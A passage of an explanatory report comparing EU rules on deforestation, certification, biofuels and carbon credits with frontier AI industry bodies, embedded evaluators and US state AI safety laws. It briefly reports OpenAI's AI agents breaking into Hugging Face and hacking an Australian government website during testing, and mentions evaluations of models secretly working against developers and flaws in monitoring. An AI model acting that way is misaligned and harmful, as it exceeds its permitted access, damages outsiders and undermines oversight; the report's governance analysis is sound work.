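The EU Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. A company that first puts one of these products on the EU market must show that nobody cleared forest for it after 31 December 2020 and that the producers followed their own country's laws.

An importer of palm oil first collects the location of every plot where the palms grew and evidence that production was legal. It then assesses the risk that some of the oil breaks the rules. If the risk is more than negligible, the importer has to reduce it, for example by ordering an extra audit or dropping a supplier. Only then can it file a due diligence statement in an EU database and give customs the reference number.

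The risk assessment is lighter for about 140 countries that the EU classes as low risk, including the United States and China. HotNews.ro's *30 decembrie 2026* lists Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil as standard risk, so their exports go through all the steps.

The EU has postponed its Deforestation Regulation twice, by a year each time. In its *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026), published in May, the European Commission decided against reopening the main legal text. On 2 December, the law firm Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) still gave the start date as 30 December 2026, or 30 June 2027 for micro and small businesses set up before the end of 2024. Ireland's draft penalties include fines of up to €10 million or 4 percent of EU turnover.

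### Why a certificate is not enough

An importer may use a certificate in its risk assessment but remains liable if the assessment is wrong. The European Commission's *Guidance document for the regulation on deforestation free products* (May 2026) states that certification does not create a "green lane" through the checks.

The guidance summarises the evidence behind this choice. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment found that schemes varied in transparency, procedures and quality control, and that some private schemes lacked independent audits. It also raised concerns about enforcement and about fraud in chain-of-custody systems. The Commission also ordered a study of forest certification, published the same year, which reached similar conclusions and warned of partial or misleading information. Greenpeace's *Destruction: Certified* cited the same kinds of failure to argue for legal bans.

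This evidence shows how certification can fail, but the guidance gives no figure for how often certified goods come from cleared land. A better argument is that even an honestly issued certificate attests to something different from what the law requires. The EUDR Community of Practice's *Ad-hoc Meeting with Certification Systems* (2026), which summarizes a July meeting between schemes and a forum on the law's implementation, describes several differences.

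| Situation | Under some certification schemes | Under the EU law |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor finds a breach | The certificate can stay valid while the company fixes it | The importer must deal with the risk before selling the product |
| Someone alleges illegality | The auditor may need conclusive proof before recording a breach | The importer must show that the risk is negligible |
| The land was once forest | Cut-off dates vary, and some schemes accept compensation for clearing | Clearing after 2020 rules the product out |
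| An official asks for evidence | The importer may see only a short public summary of the audit | The importer must hand over the documents |

Mixed products are a further problem. Suppose a refinery buys 600 tonnes of certified palm oil and 400 tonnes of unknown origin and stores them in one tank. Under a system called mass balance, it can sell 600 tonnes as certified, the same amount it bought. This rewards certified growers without the cost of separate tanks, but any given tonne may contain oil from cleared land. Mass balance does not satisfy the EU law, so the importer would need to trace all 1,000 tonnes.

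*Implementing the EU Deforestation Regulation* (Porteron and Forbicini, 2026), written for the environmental group ECOS, reviews ten schemes, including FSC, PEFC and RSPO. It finds wide differences in how they handle tracing and mixed products, and criticises auditors' conflicts of interest. It recommends surprise audits and random assignment of auditors, the remedy tested in Gujarat. It also recommends that companies record the volume of uncertified as well as certified material, because a refinery can otherwise pass off uncertified material as certified.

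### The dispute over a green lane

The European Commission also plans a public repository of certification schemes. The International Trade Centre, a UN and WTO agency, is building it, and scheme owners will supply the information. The Commission's *Implementing the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR)* describes the repository as still under construction but says it will launch before the law takes effect.

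The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *The Fair Trade Movement’s position on EUDR repositories for certification schemes* welcomes the repository as a source of information but warns that a listing could become a green lane in practice and shift work from importers to schemes and producers. Smallholders could lose buyers if they cannot produce all the documents. ATIBT, a tropical timber association, is more hopeful. Its *EUDR European Commission publishes its simplification package* accepts that there is no formal green lane but calls the plan "a significant positive signal" for certification.

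A list that schemes fill in themselves gives little reason to trust any of them. But an importer with hundreds of suppliers may treat a listing as approval anyway, especially if its competitors do.

The Dutch enforcement authority is considering relying on private schemes for some of its checks. In trial inspections, it found importers who relied on certificates as their only evidence of legality, and others who knew where crops grew but could not link a particular shipment to those plots. It is now assessing schemes, first on their independence and how they treat companies that break the rules, then on which parts of the law their audits cover. If it trusts a scheme on one point, its inspectors might not recheck that point. The authority would review this trust every year, and certified companies would still face inspections.

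The Dutch approach is a sensible compromise because it lets officials accept a good check on land boundaries without accepting a poor one on labour law. It also partly answers the schemes' complaint to the EUDR Community of Practice that they did not know whether an audit report could count as sufficient evidence or whether importers would still need the underlying documents. Two buyers may reach opposite conclusions about the same plot. The schemes also fear that each country's authority will ask for something different, and the Dutch approach will not prevent that unless other governments adopt it.

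The schemes have adapted to EU rules that do not recognise them. Preferred by Nature offers audits under an FSC "Regulatory Module" and a PEFC due diligence system, both designed for those rules. The law can therefore raise private standards without accepting the certificates, although companies must pay for the extra audit.

### The ban on carbon-neutral products

Since 27 September 2026, an EU consumer protection directive has banned advertising claims that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate because the seller bought offsets. The ban covers services as well as goods, so an airline cannot use offsets to advertise a flight as carbon neutral.

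The quality of the credits makes no difference, because even a perfectly accurate credit leaves the emissions from making the product unchanged, and EU lawmakers did not consider offsetting those emissions equivalent to cutting them. Companies can still advertise that they pay for carbon projects, as long as they do not mislead customers about what the payment achieves.

The simple claim "carbon neutral" was also the most misleading one, since a shopper who reads it on a watch has no reason to think of a plantation on another continent. Supporters of carbon markets object that companies will spend less on offset projects if they cannot make such a simple claim, and this is probably true of some companies.

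In August 2025, a regional court in Frankfurt, Germany, ruled under existing competition law that Apple's advertising of some of its watches as carbon neutral was misleading. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, had sued over the claim, which relied on credits from eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay to cover the emissions Apple had not eliminated. The court found that leases on 75 percent of the project's land would run out in 2029, with no guarantee of renewal, whereas consumers would expect the carbon to stay stored until around 2050. Apple defended its approach.

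The court had to examine the project's leases to reach that result. Under the new ban, a judge only needs to establish that the claim depends on offsets, which makes cases much cheaper to bring.

The same directive strengthens some private schemes by prohibiting sustainability labels unless a public authority created them or they rest on a certification scheme. The scheme must be open to all companies, consult outside groups and have an independent third party monitor compliance. Companies can therefore keep using a label such as FSC's but must remove green logos they invented themselves.

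A second law, the Green Claims proposal of March 2023, would have required an accredited verifier to review the evidence for an environmental claim before a company used it. An earlier Commission study had found that 53 percent of the green claims it examined were vague, misleading or unfounded. In June 2025, days before negotiators were due to finish, the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal because of the burden on very small firms. Italy also withdrew its support, and the talks stopped. The EU had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025. Without it, campaigners and competitors have to challenge most false claims after they appear in advertisements.

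### Waste oil that may not be waste

The EU relied on private certificates for biofuels before it began to doubt them. Fuel made from used cooking oil can count double toward national transport targets, so the oil is worth more than its energy content would justify and can sell for more than fresh palm oil. A dishonest trader can then profit by relabelling fresh oil as waste, which laboratory tests cannot always detect.

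Auditors can't easily catch this, because the oil may come from thousands of restaurants and an auditor who visits a collection company mostly sees its records. In 2023, European producers complained about a surge of cheap biodiesel from China and suspected that some of it contained palm oil. In early 2025, the Commission reported that it had found systemic weaknesses in the audits but no proof of fraud.

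The campaign group Transport & Environment found another warning sign in palm oil mill effluent, a liquid waste whose oil also qualifies for extra credit. It estimated that Europe used nearly two million tonnes of fuel from this source in 2023, although only about one million could be collected worldwide. These estimates are rough, but only a very large error would explain a gap of that size.

In March 2025 ISCC, the largest biofuel scheme, disclosed that the Commission had proposed that for two and a half years governments would not have to accept its certificates for waste-based fuels. ISCC objected, citing the extra controls it had introduced. It had reason to complain about being singled out, because rival schemes use the same auditing model and traders could have moved to one of them.

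The EU has also added public checks to the certificates. Besides its common audit rules, it set up a database where companies record each consignment as it moves along the supply chain. This makes it harder to sell the same tonne twice, but it does not reveal a false description in the first entry. Germany's cabinet tried to close that gap in December 2025 by approving a bill to end double counting and to exclude fuel from producers that refuse visits by government inspectors. Private auditors would keep their role, but officials could check their work at the producers' sites.

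### Why the EU shut out foreign credits, then planned to readmit them

From 2008 to 2020, companies in the EU's emissions trading system could use credits from the Kyoto Protocol's mechanisms to meet part of their obligations. They used more than a billion credits in the first five years. The financial crisis also cut industrial output in those years, so companies already had more emission allowances than they needed. The credits added to this surplus, and in 2013 the price of an allowance fell below €5 a tonne, too low to give many companies a reason to cut emissions.

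Doubts about quality grew too. In 2013 the EU banned credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas that some chemical plants had overproduced to earn them. In 2014 European leaders decided to meet their 2030 target entirely within the EU, which ended the use of foreign credits from 2021. A 2016 Oeko-Institut study for the Commission later supported that decision, estimating that 85 percent of the Clean Development Mechanism projects it covered were unlikely to deliver reductions that were both additional and not overestimated.

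These credits were issued under a UN system, so the EU's refusal was not aimed specifically at private programmes. The EU wanted better credits, a higher carbon price and more investment at home.

The EU has since partly reversed its position. Its climate target for 2040 is a 90 percent cut from 1990 levels. From 2036, international credits may supply up to 5 percentage points of that cut. Several governments refused to support the target without this concession. The EU's scientific advisers had opposed it, warning that credits could divert money from domestic investment.

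If the EU used its full allowance of credits, it would need to cut its own emissions by only 85 percent. If just 16 percent of the credits represented real emission reductions, the share that Probst and colleagues estimated for earlier projects, they would add 0.8 percentage points instead of 5, and the cut the EU reported as 90 percent would actually be 85.8 percent.

The Commission's 2025 proposal would count the credits toward the EU's target but would not let companies use them to meet their obligations in the carbon market. That protects the carbon price better than the old system did. The quality of the credits depends on rules the EU has yet to write, including rules on how much it will rely on private programmes' methods and auditors.

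### Zimbabwe's claim on carbon revenue

In May 2023 Zimbabwe's government announced that it was taking control of carbon trading and that existing agreements were void. The government would take half of all revenue, and at least 20 percent would go to local investors or communities. Foreign investors could keep at most 30 percent, even if they had expected most of the money.

The announcement affected Kariba, the country's best-known forest project, five months before Verra stopped issuing credits to it. Journalists had already questioned the project's accounts, but the government mainly demanded money. A larger public share does not correct an inflated baseline, and it gives the state a reason to want more credits, because the treasury also earns more when the baseline is generous.

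Developers objected that nobody would invest in a forest for decades if a government could cancel the contract. In August the government retreated, issuing regulations that let developers keep 70 percent of the proceeds for the first ten years. But the government's claim had a reasonable basis, because the carbon was in Zimbabwean forests and Zimbabwe could not count any reduction it authorised for export toward its own climate target. Private registries, which record who owns credits, cannot decide what the host country should receive for them.

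### National palm oil standards

Indonesia and Malaysia, which produce most of the world's palm oil, set up their own certification schemes. Indonesia launched Indonesian Sustainable Palm Oil (ISPO) in 2011 and made it compulsory for plantation companies. The country's palm oil association left RSPO that year and backed the national scheme. Malaysia launched Malaysian Sustainable Palm Oil (MSPO) in 2013 as a voluntary standard and made it compulsory in 2020.

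Both governments objected to foreign buyers and campaigners deciding what counted as sustainable. They also argued that RSPO was too expensive for smallholders, who farm about 40 percent of Indonesia's palm area. Both complaints could be made even if RSPO's certificates were accurate. Many growers disliked RSPO because it required more than the law did.

Defenders of RSPO reply that a scheme built on national law cannot correct weaknesses in that law. ISPO mainly checks whether growers follow Indonesian rules, which allow companies to clear some natural forest on land zoned for farming. RSPO has banned such clearing since 2018. But RSPO covers only growers who choose to join, while Malaysia had certified more than 90 percent of its planted area within a few years of making MSPO compulsory. A modest rule that officials enforce on nearly every grower may protect more forest than a strict one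 that the worst growers avoid.

EU demand now influences the national schemes too. The European Commission reports that Malaysia has aligned its palm oil, rubber and timber standards with the information importers need under the deforestation law, and that Indonesia is adapting its own. But neither country's palm oil certificate gives imports automatic clearance under the law, because the Commission's guidance applies the same limit to public schemes as to private ones.

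Indonesian timber is a partial exception. Under an agreement with the EU, Indonesia has issued export licences since 2016 that certify timber as legal, and the EU's deforestation law accepts a valid licence as proof of legality. The EU negotiated the checks behind the licence with Indonesia's government and can hold it to the agreement. The importer must still show that the timber did not come from deforested land. If the timber has only an FSC certificate, the importer must also prove that it is legal.

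## Frontier AI industry bodies compared with sustainability standard-setters

Frontier AI has hardly any certificates or credits for governments to accept or refuse, unlike forestry, palm oil and carbon. AI developers have set up an industry body that publishes guidance, and two of them have let outside evaluators into their offices, but nobody certifies models against a safety standard that all developers share.

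### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's news items. The Forum is a non-profit in the American tax category for business associations. According to its *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees, their representatives make up its board, and it does not lobby.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Judging by their titles, most work on policy or public affairs. The Forum had $3 million in operating revenue in its 2025 financial year.

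No outside group has a vote in the Frontier Model Forum. The founders promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives in their launch statement, *Our purpose*. The Forum's website still described such a board in September 2024 but no longer did two years later. The board would only have given advice, like the MSC's two councils.

Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires companies joining the Forum to show that they can build or deploy frontier models at scale. They must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. These are sensible conditions for entry, but the criteria include no later inspection and no procedure for expelling a member that stops meeting them.

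The Forum's main products are briefs and technical reports on subjects such as biosafety tests and third-party assessments. It also manages a $12 million research fund, paid for by its founders and several philanthropies. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Experts from its member companies helped write it. Assessors score how much dangerous capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites public comments until 21 December, and the Forum will review them in consultation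 with its members. FSC and RSPO also consult the public, but their NGO members then vote.

The jailbreak rating method is more like a compatibility standard, such as one for plug shapes, than a rule restricting logging. Each company benefits if the others score jailbreaks the same way, because they can compare findings and fix the worst ones first. A rule that made a company delay a release until it had fixed a serious jailbreak would be much harder to agree on, since the company would lose sales while its rivals kept selling. The Forum's guidance covers some expensive decisions, such as when a model needs stronger safeguards, but members choose whether to follow it.

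The nearest thing to a binding rule is the safety policy that each developer writes for itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies by August 2025. These policies are company codes of conduct, and each developer can rewrite its own policy. An evaluator who checks a developer against its policy is therefore in a weaker position than a forest auditor, whose client can't change FSC's standard.

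### The Partnership on AI and formal standards bodies

The Partnership on AI is older and broader. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its members now include universities, media organisations and campaign groups. It publishes voluntary guidance, including advice on releasing large AI models, but does not audit anyone. Non-profits have seats on its board, but seats for outsiders achieve little if an organisation has no rules to enforce. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes.

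Formal standards bodies do have auditors. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, in which national standards bodies vote. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Private certifiers audit companies against it, and accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had received a certificate.

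That certificate shows that a company has procedures for assessing risks and assigning responsibility, not that a particular model is safe. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing more detailed standards to support the EU's AI law, but its work has run late.

### A planned authority for auditors

A more ambitious industry body may be coming. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

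Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would act as an accreditor for frontier AI, as ASI does in the FSC system. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have founded the body that certifies their own auditors, whereas ASI approves auditors for thousands of companies that had no part in creating it.

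The planners' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the American brokerage firms that fund it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. American law also requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order did not win enough support. Without a law behind the new authority, a developer it expelled could keep selling its models.

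Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some people in the industry also fear that the authority could shut out competitors, especially those that release their models openly. This kind of capture differs from the one FSC's founders feared. Large developers might accept strict rules because smaller rivals would find compliance harder to afford.

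The choice of advisers could create another conflict. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) reports that the planners have considered METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. If she accepted, she would advise a body that decides whether METR and its competitors are fit to audit.

### Which scheme does the Forum resemble?

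The table leaves out the planned authority, because its founders have not settled its powers or membership.

| | FSC | MSC | RSPO | Verra's VCS | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | NGOs, traders, foresters | Unilever, WWF | Unilever, growers, WWF | Think tank, business groups | Four AI developers | Technology companies | National standards bodies |
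| Votes outside industry | Two thirds | No member votes | 25% | No member votes | None | Some board seats | Varies by country |
| Public standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Guidance only | Guidance only | Yes, for a fee |
| Independent accreditor | ASI | ASI | ASI | Outside accreditation bodies | None | None | Accreditation bodies |
| Who pays the auditor | Forest manager | Fishery | Grower | Project developer | No audits | No audits | Certified company |
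| Complaints | Auditor, ASI or FSC | Independent adjudicator | Two panels of members | Auditor or Verra | No certificate to contest | No certificate to contest | Certifier or accreditor |
| Sanctions | Loss of certificate | Loss of certificate | Suspension or expulsion | Credits refused, project suspended | No certificate to withdraw | No certificate to withdraw | Loss of certificate |

Of the four sustainability schemes, RSPO is the most similar to the Forum, because the companies that would have to follow the rules hold much of the power to write them. But the Forum differs from RSPO on every row, most importantly in having no outside votes, audits or sanctions.

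The early Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the American forest industry ran for itself, is a better match for the Frontier Model Forum. SFI later added outside audits and stricter rules, so the Forum could change too. But SFI had to compete with the Forest Stewardship Council for buyers such as Home Depot. The Forum has no rival run jointly with environmental or consumer groups, and no customer has threatened to leave its members for one.

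### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent experts test frontier AI models, but developers choose these experts, much as forest managers choose their auditors, and decide what they may see. Payment varies. METR, for example, has said that it takes no fees from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on access that a developer can decline to renew.

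On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give third-party evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. The promises followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each placed one researcher at OpenAI. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on devices that stayed in the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently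 disclose any removals.

Anthropic announced new terms for the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. METR can publicly challenge a redaction, which is a large improvement on the terms at OpenAI that summer.

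Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These are good criteria, but Anthropic both wrote them and decides who meets them. It is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm with which it has a commercial partnership. An accreditor with its own rules could decide whether such a partnership makes a firm unsuitable.

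OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is assessing alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.
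- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

Goodfire's task sounds more like consultancy than an audit, while Apollo Research's is closer to the September promise. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and will be allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. That right matters because readers can otherwise mistake a narrow check for a full one, as buyers did with some carbon audits.

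Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably discourage employees from sharing bad news. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

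Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that their access falls short of the pledge. That seems fair, since a four-month pilot with approved contacts is more than any forest auditor gets but is temporary and doesn't match an employee's access. Anthropic has come much closer with METR, although it can still change the terms.

Both companies have also signed a White House accord. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Unless somebody else sets the auditors' terms, each company will again negotiate them with its own auditor.

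### A handful of developers

RSPO has thousands of members and could expel one with little effect, but the Forum has only six. If they all paid equal fees, expelling one would reduce the Forum's income by about $500,000 a year, or a sixth. The Forum would also lose much of its claim to speak for the industry.

AI evaluators face the same problem. A forest auditor who fails one client can seek work at more than a thousand other certified forests, but an evaluator who offends one large AI developer may lose access to a substantial part of the field, even if it never charged a fee. Randomly assigning evaluators would help less than random assignment did in Gujarat, because few organisations have the necessary expertise and METR already works at both companies.

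Because there are few frontier AI developers, thorough checks are affordable. A forest auditor sees only a sample of the trees, whereas six evaluators can spend months inside one AI company, following a model from training to internal use. A shared fund could pay for such teams at every major developer, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to make sure that evaluators have funding and access. The fund would need a manager who does not answer to the developers.

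### Tests that go out of date

An MSC certificate lasts five years, and fish stocks usually change slowly enough for annual checks to be useful. An AI test can become meaningless within months when a new model is released. The Forum defines frontier models by comparison with models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a model can stop qualifying as frontier long before an MSC-style certificate would expire.

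A scheme could instead certify how the developer works, including when it tests models, who can stop a release and how it handles incidents. FSC similarly certifies the management of a forest, not each tree. Such a certificate would last longer but reveal less, because a company can follow every procedure and still miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. The best argument for embedding evaluators in the company is that they can adapt their tests as the models change.

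### Harm to people who bought nothing

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and hacked the Australian government's website, though neither organization was using those agents. Because such harm can fall on outsiders, customers may have little reason to demand protection against it.

Sustainability schemes also have the problem that the people harmed are not the buyers. The Cambodian families who lost their land were not sugar buyers, and B&Q's customers did not live in the rainforest. Campaigners dealt with this by making retailers fear for their reputations, and they could try the same with companies that buy AI.

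The bigger difference is how much it matters when one company stays outside the scheme. If certified growers manage 90 percent of a country's palm area well, they protect a lot of forest, whatever the other 10 percent do. A dangerous AI system from a single developer could harm people everywhere, so a scheme that covers five developers out of six may leave much of the worst risk in place. Voluntary schemes are particularly weak here, because the least careful companies have the most reason to stay out.

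Customer pressure can also come too late. A shop can refuse wood before selling it, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a safety test inside OpenAI, before any customer had a decision to make.

### Could someone else play B&Q's part?

AI has no retailer that stands between many producers and the public. Developers sell directly to millions of users, and a business that wants the most capable model has only a few suppliers to choose from. Supporters of private governance suggest that large customers, insurers or cloud companies could press developers to meet safety standards instead.

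Large customers such as banks and hospitals often refuse software suppliers that lack an independent security audit, and most suppliers get one. The same customers could ask AI developers for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or a published METR report. But they would mostly ask about risks to themselves, such as leaked records or unreliable answers, and might not care about harm a model does to others, such as damage to a stranger's website.

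Insurers have a stronger interest in preventing harm to third parties, because they pay when a policyholder is liable. They could charge careless developers more or insist on an audit. But in late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI claims from their policies, and an insurer that excludes those claims has no reason to inspect developers. Policies also limit how much they pay. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and an accident could cost $100 billion, the insurer has reason to make the accident less likely, but the premium will reflect only the first $1 billion and so give the developer far too little incentive to prevent it.

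Cloud companies could act earliest, since they can refuse to supply computing power before a model exists. The largest are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all three compete with other AI developers or have invested in them. B&Q, by contrast, could stop buying from a sawmill without losing an investment. Some AI developers also run their own data centres, which makes them less dependent on cloud companies.

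Of the three, customers are the most likely to act soon, because they already know how to demand an audit. They could make developers pay for one, but they would probably leave its scope too narrow.

### The case for formal standards bodies

Another view is that AI safety should rely on bodies such as ISO and IEC rather than follow the model of FSC and RSPO. These bodies already have voting procedures, a supply of certifiers, and accreditors to oversee those certifiers. No small group of developers controls them, and trade rules favour international standards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares five developers' safety policies with international risk management standards, which it describes as consensus documents that draw on decades of best practice.

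That experience is useful for problems AI shares with other dangerous industries, such as recording incidents, assigning responsibility and keeping auditors independent. It is less useful for deciding which biological test a new model must pass, because nobody has decades of practice to write down. Standards bodies also usually review their documents only every few years. Large companies can afford to send more experts to the committees than campaign groups can, so industry may dominate the drafting even without a formal majority.

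Formal bodies also cannot enforce rules that are expensive to follow. Developers might adopt an ISO standard for reporting incidents because they would all gain from a common format. But someone would have to make developers follow a rule that delays a profitable release, and ISO has no more power to do that than the Forum does.

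## How industry AI safety standards are entering law

The Frontier Model Forum cannot fine anyone, but lawmakers have begun to give legal force to rules that AI companies and their advisers helped to write. In *Governing AI through ethical standards* (2022), Auld, Casovan and colleagues drew on sustainability schemes to describe three paths for private rules:

- Oppose and fend off: companies adopt their own rules so that governments see less need to regulate.
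- Engage and push: companies and campaigners take part in public rule-making and press for the standards they prefer.
- Lead and inspire: a private group sets an example that changes what people expect, and governments may follow.

The symbolic codes of conduct that Abbott and Snidal described are examples of the first path. WWF's buyers' group took the second path when it pressed for a British woodland standard that FSC would accept. FSC began on the third path by building the labelling system that governments had rejected.

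In 2022 the researchers thought AI ethics standards mostly followed the engage-and-push path, which could favour whichever standards came first. They still expected private rules to multiply, partly because sudden events would change what people demanded. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was such an event, and within three months six companies had signed an accord at the White House and three were planning a standards body.

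### Europe's code of practice and formal standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. It leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the code in consultation with about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers had separate workshops with the drafters, and campaign groups complained that this gave industry too much influence.

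Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that breaks the Act can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the code, outside evaluators should test the riskiest models. But the developer chooses the evaluators and can go without them if it searches for qualified ones and finds none.

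Harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, would have a stronger legal effect. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. This is incorporation, as with the EU's biofuel certificates.

For some biometric systems, a company that fully applies the standards can assess itself, while one that doesn't must use an auditor approved by a national authority. A weak standard could therefore lower the requirements and also remove the outside check.

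### Company promises that a state can enforce

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer writes its own framework, much like the earlier voluntary policies. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer doesn't follow its framework.

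Developers must describe in the framework how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This wording gives the Forum's guidance a route into law, because a developer that writes the guidance into its framework can then face a penalty for ignoring it. California does not assess the guidance first, whereas ICAO assesses each carbon programme before airlines can use its credits.

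Enforcement also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company risks a penalty if it promises to withhold any model that passes a certain test and then releases one anyway, but it risks very little if it promises only to "consider further safeguards."

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on developers' own frameworks. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it.

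### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

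The developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Illinois does not approve the auditors. They check whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

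Under SB 315, Illinois can accept compliance with future federal rules in place of compliance with its own if the federal rules require equivalent audits and incident reports. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly proposed accepting a developer's agreement to be bound by the EU code, but SB 315 contains no such option.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about auditors. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment group, had backed the bills as complementary measures.

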